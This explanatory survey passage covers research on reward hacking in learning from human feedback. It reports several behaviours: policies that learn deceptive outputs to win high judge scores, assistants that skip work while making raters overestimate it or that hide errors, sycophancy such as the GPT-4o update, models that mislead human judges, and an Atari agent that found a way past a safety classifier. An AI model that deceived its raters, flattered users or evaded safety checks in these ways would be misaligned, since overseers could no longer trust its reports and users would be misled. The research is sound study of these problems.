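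R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast errors in the reward model eat into the gain. Take α = 1 and β = 0.3. The gain is 1 at d = 1 and 2.6 at d = 5. It stops growing where the slope, α − β − β log d, reaches zero:

log d = (1 − 0.3) / 0.3 = 2.33, so d ≈ 10.3

The gain there is about 3.1. It falls to 2.0 at d = 20 and to zero near d = 28, where log d = α/β = 3.33. Beyond that point, the trained model is worse than the one it started from.

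A distance of 10.3 means a KL divergence of 106, which is large because it adds up over an entire answer. For an answer of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), each token the trained model chooses has become about 1.7 times as likely, on average.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and even a small reduction in β has a large effect. In the example, reducing β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak to d = 20 and raises the peak gain from 3.1 to 5.0. The size of the language model used as the policy made less difference. One with 6 billion parameters peaked at about the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, though the researchers compared only these two sizes.

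Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer improves them.

Some newer methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

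### A true reward that was also a model

Measuring these curves with people would have required a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and treated its score as the "true" reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Their formula therefore describes what goes wrong when one model imperfectly copies another. It leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation.

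*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger gold judge, the language model gpt-oss-120b, and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When policies were trained on smaller judges that scored without reasoning first, the usual pattern appeared, with the training reward rising and the gold judge's scores eventually falling. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the policies trained on them earned very high scores from the gold judge.

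Inspection showed that those policies had learned to produce deceptive outputs that the gold judge scored highly. The same strategy also earned high scores from other automated judges. In the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won about 90% of its comparisons with a stronger commercial model. The scores alone would have suggested that training had succeeded, so researchers who use a model as the true reward also need to read the answers.

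### Staying close to the starting model

The standard defence is a *KL penalty*, which subtracts from an answer's reward as training makes that answer more likely:

training reward = R(y) − λ ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

R(y) is the reward model's score and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely loses 0.69 points. On average the penalty equals λ times the KL divergence, so it keeps the model's answers close to the kind that the reward model was trained to score. But the penalty applies to real improvements as well as exploits, because both move the model away from its starting point.

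In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty but left it out because it did not improve performance.

Stopping early is still useful if developers know where to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, link the safe distance to the number of labels. Their reasoning starts from the fact that M comparisons can cover at most 2M different answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers is at most about σ√(2 ln n) above average. The possible gain in true reward is therefore limited to

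σ√(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. With σ = 1 and p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9, and a million allow 5.4. The useful KL divergence rises from 7.6 to 14.5. A thousand times as many labels thus buys less than twice the distance and about 40% more reward.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 simulated labels, the best achievable reward followed this square-root-of-a-logarithm curve closely, though a plain logarithm sometimes fitted about as well. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so developers can't simply adopt 14.5 as their limit.

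Other researchers want to let the model move further, but in safer directions. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that exploits are often narrow peaks in the learned reward. For example, an odd format may lead a judge to accept a wrong answer when a slightly different format would not. Near such a peak, small changes to the policy change the reward a lot. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the squared size of the reward's gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions.

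In one run on school mathematics problems, the gradient grew sharply just as the true reward collapsed, and the new penalty prevented the collapse. The new penalty also did better than a KL penalty across the paper's other language-model experiments. But a learned reward can also be wrong over a broad, flat region, perhaps by steadily preferring long answers, and the theory behind the method does not cover that case.

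### Averaging several reward models

An exploit that gets a high score from one reward model may not get one from another. Suppose three models score a good answer 5, 5 and 4, and an exploit 9, 2 and 1. The exploit scores higher under the first model, but the good answer has the higher average (4.7 against 4) and the higher minimum (4 against 1). If all three models overrate the exploit, scoring it 9, 8 and 9, using the average or the minimum doesn't help.

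Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much such shared mistakes reduce the benefit. If J judges have errors of the same size, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ on average, the ensemble is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. When they tested four real reward models, the result was about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

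They also show that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Disagreement suggests individual errors, which averaging already reduces. Unanimous praise may mean an answer is good or that it exploits a weakness common to every judge. Telling these apart requires outside evidence, such as a checkable solution or a person's verdict.

In a test on 120 mathematics problems, each judge or panel picked one of 32 answers from a small language model. Panels of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 5.8. Choosing by the panel's average score gave a correct answer on only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than the plain average, within the uncertainty. The panel's predicted scores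 were less exaggerated, so it is more useful for detecting inflated scores than for picking correct answers.

Training against an ensemble optimizes its score more strongly than picking from 32 answers does. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained on the average verdict of four evaluators, including the model itself. Training was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the average verdict kept rising.

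### Collecting new labels

Language-model developers can also do what worked in the Atari games and ask for new labels as the model changes. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k rounds of labelling, each covering an equal part of the distance:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.3, this would raise the best possible gain from 3.1 with one round to 12.4 with four. The calculation assumes that every round works as well as the first, which Gao and colleagues expected to stop holding after some number of rounds.

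Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on small language models, with a larger reward model as the judge. In each round, the judge compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. After one round, training beyond a KL divergence of about 200 drove the true reward below zero, but after four rounds the reward was still positive at that distance. The gains levelled off after the third round, and nothing the researchers tried eliminated overoptimisation.

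The choice of labels and starting policy made a large difference. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds added little, though it helped more when the models were larger. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit a reward model, even after the reward model improved.

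The experiment shows that new labels can correct a learned reward that poorly matches the judge's preferences. Because the judge was again a model, the experiment didn't test whether people would notice the faults in a more capable model's answers.

### Keeping a faulty reward and correcting it

A hand-written reward usually contains useful information even when it has loopholes. In CoastRunners, for example, the targets lie along the route, and an ordinary player who races well hits many of them. Learning the whole objective from comparisons discards this information, so some methods keep the written reward and try to limit the harm its loopholes cause.

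In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan start from a reference policy that already behaves acceptably and assume that the written reward has some correlation r with the true reward under that policy. By their definition, as summarised in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), reward hacking occurs when optimising the written reward leaves the agent with less true reward than the reference policy earned.

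Their method penalises changes in how often the agent visits each situation. A KL penalty on actions can miss such changes, because a boat needs only a few different turns to leave the course and spend the rest of the race in a lagoon. If μ and ν are the shares of time that the new policy and the reference policy spend in each situation, the penalty is

σ√(1 − r²) × √χ², where χ² = Σ μ²/ν − 1

and σ is the spread of the written reward under the reference policy. Suppose the reference boat spends 1% of its time in the lagoon and the new one spends 90%. Then χ² is about 80. With σ = 1 and r = 0.9, the penalty is 3.9, so circling has to raise the average written reward by more than 3.9 before it counts as an improvement. With r = 0.5, the threshold is 7.7.

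If the correlation r is correct, a policy that clears the threshold is guaranteed to improve the true reward. In several simulated environments with faulty rewards, this penalty led to more true reward than the usual limit on action probabilities. In practice, r is hard to determine because it depends on the true reward, which nobody can measure directly. Human feedback could help by providing a reference policy that imitates people, or judgements from which to estimate r.

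*Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), instead treats the written reward itself as a piece of human feedback. A designer usually has certain situations in mind and picks a reward that works well in them. The method therefore asks which true rewards would have made the designer's choice sensible. If w is a possible true reward and w̃ is the one the designer wrote, it assumes that

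P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(κ × the return under w of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the designer's situations)

where κ reflects how careful the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a range of plausible true rewards.

Suppose a designer tests a robot on maps of grass and dirt, and the written reward happens to give lava a value of 0. Lava never appeared on those maps, so the 0 is no evidence of what the designer thinks of lava. The robot later has to choose between an eight-move path and a five-move shortcut across two cells of lava, losing 1 point per move. Under the written reward, the shortcut scores −5 and the longer path −8. If a lava cell could equally well be worth −10, 0 or +10, the shortcut still has the better average, but its worst case is −25, so a robot that plans for the worst plausible reward takes the longer path.

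Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps where lava appeared only after the designer had chosen the reward. Robots that planned cautiously in this way entered the lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. But such a robot would also avoid harmless or useful terrain that the designer had never considered. The method offers less protection when the designer considered a situation but misjudged it, because it assumes that the written reward works reasonably well in the situations it was designed for.

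A person who watches the agent can supply the missing information. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) have a person look through some of the agent's recorded behaviour and mark what it should have done at certain steps. The agent estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in state s, and training reduces the loss

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

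where a* is the person's choice. The margin m(a) is zero for that choice and a fixed positive number for every other action. If the agent values its favourite action at 6 and the person's choice at 4, a margin of 1 gives a loss of 3. The loss reaches zero only when the person's choice is worth at least 1 more than any alternative. Ibarz and colleagues applied the same kind of pressure to their expert's recorded actions.

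The agent then resumes learning from the written reward while still applying the margin loss. Through this learning, each correction also changes the value of earlier actions that lead towards the corrected state. To save human effort, a slowly updated copy of the agent's network suggests labels for steps that nobody has corrected. The person then reviews new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

In Atari games and simulated highway driving, this method brought the agents closer to the intended behaviour than the methods it was compared with, and with less training. Corrections reduced the harm from a faulty reward, and the reward helped the agents do better than they would have with imperfect corrections alone. But each signal can make up for the other only where their errors differ. If the boat earns reward for circling and the person doesn't recognise this as a fault, neither signal teaches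 the agent to stop.

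## What happens when the human judges are mistaken?

In an early experiment with human comparisons, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which made the human judges think it was holding the object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

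The reward model correctly predicted that people would approve. In overoptimisation, by contrast, training exploits differences between a reward model's predictions and people's actual judgements. More labels from the same camera angle would only have made the reward model more confident that hovering in front of the object was right. The judges' errors also don't average out as random labelling mistakes do, because everyone who watches from that angle is likely to make the same one.

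### Judges who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what training does when raters see an incomplete record. If o is the record and s is a course of events that could have produced it, the rater has a belief B(s|o) about how likely each s is. With G(s) as the return, the rater judges by

apparent return = Σ B(s|o) G(s)

Ordinary preference learning treats these judgements as if they were about G itself, so the agent, given enough comparisons, learns the policy with the highest apparent return.

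In an example based on one of their scenarios, an assistant has installed the programming language Python and can now add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5 points and failure is worth −1. By default, the log records only errors. A detailed setting also records success, but the user dislikes the long log, which lowers the value of success to 4. The rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, either the installation worked or the assistant never tried.

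The table compares each option's real return with what two raters think it is worth. When the log doesn't show whether NumPy was installed, the trusting rater thinks there is a 90% chance that it was, and the sceptical rater thinks there is a 10% chance.

| Option | Real return | Trusting rater | Sceptical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
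| Skip the installation | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The default log is actually the best option, but neither rater's feedback leads to it. With the trusting rater, the assistant learns to skip the job and get credit for it anyway. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, looking better by making the rater overestimate the result. With the sceptical rater, the assistant gives up half a point of real return to prove that it did the work, which they call *overjustification*. The assistant switches between these behaviours when the rater's trust is 30%, and the default log doesn't look best at any level of trust.

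Lang and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If what happened fully determines the record the judges see, and training favors a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, then the suboptimal policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same holds for methods that train directly on comparisons without a reward model. In practice, judges often see only part of what happened. For example, ChatGPT users can rate an answer without seeing the web pages it drew on.

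Giving raters a fuller view removes the problem if their judgments of what they see are sound. When raters see everything and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, their comparisons determine every return up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. The white lines worked because they gave raters the missing information about depth. If full inspection of every case is impractical, developers can combine a few thorough checks with many less thorough ones.

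Another solution is to model what the rater believes. Suppose the learning program is given the sceptical rater's belief that a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success. The rater values that log at 0.5, and other comparisons show that skipping is worth 0, so success must be worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. In simulations, this correction led to the best policy with both the trusting and the sceptical rater. The assumed belief doesn't have to be exactly right, because in cases like this one small errors in it cause only small errors in the inferred return.

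The correction can fail when different events always leave the same record. In another scenario, the assistant can suppress error messages while installing graphics software. A successful installation looks the same to raters with or without suppression, so their comparisons can be used to infer only an average of the two outcomes' values. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with suppression would fit the feedback as well as the true one, and an assistant trained on it would learn to hide errors. This happened in one of two simulated cases using the corrected method. In the other, the assistant learned the best policy, but Lang and colleagues attribute that to luck. Real raters' beliefs would also be hard to obtain, since they differ from person to person.

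### Agreeing with the user

People who judge a chatbot's answer can read all of it and still not know whether it is true. Training on their approval may encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to have written it, and they sometimes abandoned correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure. One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

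To test whether human judgements encourage this, the researchers had a language model describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used those features to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

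In a more direct test, crowd-workers compared two answers to a user who believed something false. One corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed convincingly. The 266 misconceptions ranged from easy to hard, and the crowd-workers could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was hard. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than the explained correction 45% of the time.

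This shows that approval can reward sycophancy, but not that approval is the main cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three open models after each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*), and finally learned from preferences. Before this last stage, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

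In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did so. Yang and colleagues found that their text-prediction models often gave way, so the two studies disagree about this first stage. Both results are compatible with supervised fine-tuning being a major source of this behavior. However, Yang and colleagues studied models trained on prepared sets of comparisons, so we can learn little from them about training on ratings from a chatbot's own users.

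### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI used such ratings for an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, including newer data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and gives no results from removing one change at a time, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown.

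The checks before release partly relied on the same kind of approval. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to change its training and its standing instructions to the model. It later said it would also test for sycophancy before releases and let testers' doubts block a release.

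User studies help explain why approval failed as a safeguard. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different standing instructions and randomly assigned people to the resulting assistants. In one study, 200 people discussed political topics with an assistant, and in the other, 198 got feedback on emails they had written. The table shows how often three of the assistants were accurate in a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer.

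| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Agree with the user and validate their views | 8.7% |

In this experiment, people found the most accurate assistant, which stood its ground, less respectful and less satisfying than the others, so a developer who chose by satisfaction would have rejected it. But the strongly sycophantic assistant did not get significantly better ratings than the one without special instructions.

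### Has sycophancy declined?

AI assistants were still sycophantic in 2026. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations with a simulated user who pushed for a favoured answer over five messages. Another AI model judged the replies. Without special instructions, the models failed 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 conversations that tested for sycophancy. In 94% of the failures, the fault appeared after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that one of the eight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had failed.

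Instructions to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy but made replies colder, as the table shows for two of the models. The researchers measured coldness in 110 other conversations, where cold replies were mainly ones that ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared, such as fear or frustration.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
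|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | under 2% | 8.2% | under 2% |

The researchers tuned the third set of instructions to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even so, the results suggest another reading of the user studies. Naveed and Fain's most accurate assistant had instructions to remain respectful, but its replies may still have been colder. If so, some of the low ratings were a reasonable response to its manner.

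Comparisons over time show little progress in models' default behavior. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports no significant trend since 2024, and every model in its comparison tended to side with the user. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) follows three generations of Google's Gemini models. Their average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0, which was not significantly different from the generation 2.0 score. Testing has improved more clearly, and now covers whole conversations and separates sycophancy from ordinary warmth. There is also better evidence that instructions alone can remove much of the problem.

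### Wrong answers that look right

Someone who knows the right answer can spot sycophancy fairly easily, but an answer that looks right even to a careful judge is harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for such answers in two tasks with known solutions. A language model either chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, or wrote a program.

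For the story questions, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and the other to general chatbot comparisons. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because human judges tended to write a few simple tests. People then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing which came from before training and which from after. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per story question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program.

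| Measure | Story questions, specific reward | Story questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong human judgements, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were correct barely more often than before. With the specific reward, people's judgments of the story answers became less accurate than chance. People used the full three minutes on the story questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the judges' own tests. One passed every test its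 judge had written but only 27% of the full set.

However, a later review of the code casts doubt on what caused this. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the ICLR Blogposts site, points out that the reward models for the story questions were never given the story. The language model was usually given only a short part of it, and in about 87% of cases that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore reward persuasive arguments but had almost no way to reward correct ones. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since human judges often have limited information too, but their paper did not mention these restrictions.

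The reviewers repeated the training with the general reward, a newer language model and the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they removed the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human judgements. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, which had a similar but milder fault that cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

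The original experiment still shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people, but it is weak evidence that this normally happens when developers train on human preferences. Its reward models lacked information they needed to score answers accurately, much like the raters in the NumPy example, who judged the work without seeing whether it had been done. Giving the reward models that information was part of the change that restored the incentive to answer correctly.

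### Helping the judges

Another AI model can help judges by pointing out possible mistakes. A critic might find an input on which a program fails, which the judge can then check by running the program. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, so the judge also hears the case against a wrong one. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which each method helped on tasks that people can't easily check. In the debate study, the judges could not read the whole story they were asked about, and more persuasive debaters led them to more truthful answers. Critiques helped people catch bugs in code written by AI. But Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such help did not test it on subtle, misleading errors, though one study of critiques did.

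An AI judge that applies written principles can also replace the person. Claude 2's reward model learned partly from AI judgements of harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues tested a very simple principle by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation that this reward model scored. They then used the reward model to pick the best of up to 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. It chose truthful answers more often with the request than without it, but still did much worse than an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, the ideal judge ended up with a sycophantic answer in about 25% of cases, compared with about 75% for the reward model without the request.

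This test used questions that lay judges found hard, but it involved choosing among answers rather than training on the judge's verdicts. Training can produce answers that exploit the judge, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges. Pulipaka and colleagues used a judge that applied ten written rules and agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. They still advise against using it as a reward, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the rules. An AI judge also can't make up for missing information. If it is given only the installation log, it has to guess whether NumPy is installed, just as a person would.

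Feedback is more reliable once the consequences are known. If the user waits to rate the assistant until they have run a program that needs NumPy, they will find out whether it is installed even if the log is silent. Their ratings then match the real returns, and the assistant's best choice is the default log. In the closest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their output was correct. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This supports rewarding results on tasks that are hard to judge at a glance, but the experiment used answer keys and full sets of tests to check correctness, not ratings from people who had experienced the consequences.

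Rewarding outcomes can also correct for a judge's dislike of being contradicted. In Naveed and Fain's email study, the accurate assistant received lower satisfaction ratings, but the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between the assistants. A reward based on email quality would therefore not have penalised the accurate assistant, though it would not have favoured it either. For advice about a career or an illness, the outcome may take years to appear and depend on much besides the advice, which brings back the problem of sparse reward.

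Expert judges may recognise mistakes that others miss, but they need time and access to the facts. Wen and colleagues' judges had relevant experience and still accepted many wrong answers in the few minutes they had. The reference answers to the story questions came from several people working without a time limit. The study did not compare judges of different ability, so it can't separate the effect of expertise from that of time. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something odd about the GPT-4o update when user ratings were favourable, which suggests that experts can notice a fault that ordinary users have not flagged. However, the testers were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy.

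## Can a person block dangerous actions while the agent learns?

People rate or compare behaviour after it happens. That is soon enough to correct a boat that circles a lagoon, but a robot that steps into the water is lost before anyone can give feedback. To prevent even the first such accident, a person has to see what the agent is about to do and stop it.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes how a person could block dangerous moves on a board with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into lava, the person blocks the move. The agent stays where it is and receives a reward of −200 or less, so it becomes less likely to try again. On a small board, a program can store every blocked move in a table, and the person can leave once the table is complete.

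The person's knowledge can be approximate. Suppose their estimate of each action's value is never off by more than 5 points, and they block only actions that look more than 10 points worse than the best one. Then they will never block the best action, and any action they allow will be at most 20 points worse. These losses can still add up over an episode.

### A classifier takes over

Most tasks have far too many situations for a table. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) instead train a neural network classifier to imitate the person's decisions. At first, a person watches every step for *catastrophic* actions, those that would be unacceptable even from a beginner. A learner driver may drive too slowly, for example, but must never hit a pedestrian. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe one to the environment and gives the agent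 a penalty in place of its reward. The program records each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.

The classifier trains on these records. Once it does well on examples held back from training, it replaces the person and keeps blocking dangerous actions for as long as the agent runs. The scheme works with any learning algorithm because it changes only the actions that reach the environment and the rewards the agent receives.

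The classifier gives each action a danger score between 0 and 1, and the program blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Suppose two dangerous actions score 0.9 and 0.3, while two harmless ones score 0.4 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 lets one dangerous action through. A threshold of 0.2 stops both, but also blocks a harmless one. Letting a dangerous action through can do permanent damage, whereas blocking a harmless one usually just slows learning. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn the task.

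### Three Atari games

Two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching slowed-down games for about 4.5 hours. The classifier then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one outcome to forbid in each game.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | What replaced a blocked action | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up | None |
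| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | Another action of the agent's choice | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 forbidden outcomes in each game, and the Road Runner agent died about once every 200 frames. Blocking did not appear to slow learning in any game.

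The Pong classifier also worked for agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. One period of human oversight can therefore serve several agents, at least when the danger is this simple. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, even a fiftyfold reduction in deaths left one every 10,000 frames, which would be far too many for a physical robot.

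### How an agent got past the classifier

In Road Runner, a bird flees from a coyote, and the agent can score more points by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of level 1, where it earns more points than on the harder level 2. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

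The classifier was trained on 20,000 frames from the agent's early play and stayed the same as the agent's behaviour changed. The top of the screen looks different from the rest of the game. As with the frozen reward models of Ibarz and colleagues, training then led the agent to seek out a situation that the classifier misclassified, so a rare error became frequent.

Labelling mistakes contributed too. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the average death rate twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to the 0.0001 in the table. The agent could still find another exploit later in training, so Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as its behaviour changes.

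*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) also found that a classifier can do well in tests and still let many accidents through. The study compared two agents on the island board of Leike and colleagues and on a 4 × 4 board with fire. A person blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps before a classifier took over. One agent learned directly from its rewards, and the other began by planning with a learned model of the board. The table shows how often each agent entered water or fire during training.

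| Agent | Island, no classifier | Island, with classifier | Fire, no classifier | Fire, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directly | 188 | 157 | 162 | 54 |
| Planned first | 100 | 22 | 49 | 7 |

On the island, the directly learning agent's classifier caught 96% of dangerous moves on held-out examples, yet falls dropped by only 17%. The planning agent's classifier caught all of them in its test, but the agent still fell in 22 times. The agents may have reached situations unlike the test examples. They may also have kept trying dangerous moves until the classifier missed one, since even a 4% miss rate allows many accidents over thousands of attempts.

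Planning helped partly because it gave the classifier better examples. After 1,000 steps of human oversight, 19% of its blocks were needless, compared with 30% for the classifier trained on the other agent. After 2,000 steps, it made no mistakes on the test, while the other classifier blocked needlessly 22% of the time.

### Why a penalty is not enough

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a large enough penalty could make blocking unnecessary, using agents that had human blocking at first and only penalties afterwards. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so a forbidden action was never worthwhile. The agents with penalties caused far less harm than agents without oversight, but their rate of harm did not fall to zero in any game.

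One reason to block dangerous actions instead of penalizing them is that the agent has to do harm before it can learn from a penalty, as on the island board. In an experiment by Abel and colleagues, an agent in a simple ball-catching game received a large penalty whenever its paddle moved too fast. After 400,000 actions it had nearly learned to stay below the limit, but its total return over that time was about five times worse than that of an agent that a program had prevented from moving too fast.

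That explains the early accidents but not those that continue after the agent has learned the danger. Saunders and colleagues attribute these later accidents in Pong to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while training on something else. An agent that avoids a danger soon has no recent experience of it. Further training to improve other skills changes the network, which can start to favor the forbidden action again. The agent then tries the action, receives the penalty and learns to avoid it again.

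To test this explanation, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted forbidden actions while the classifier was still blocking them. In some runs, they switched off further learning. In others, they removed the randomness from the agent's choices, so it always took the most probable action under its policy. The table gives attempts per episode.

| How the agent chose | Learning continued | Learning switched off |
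|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

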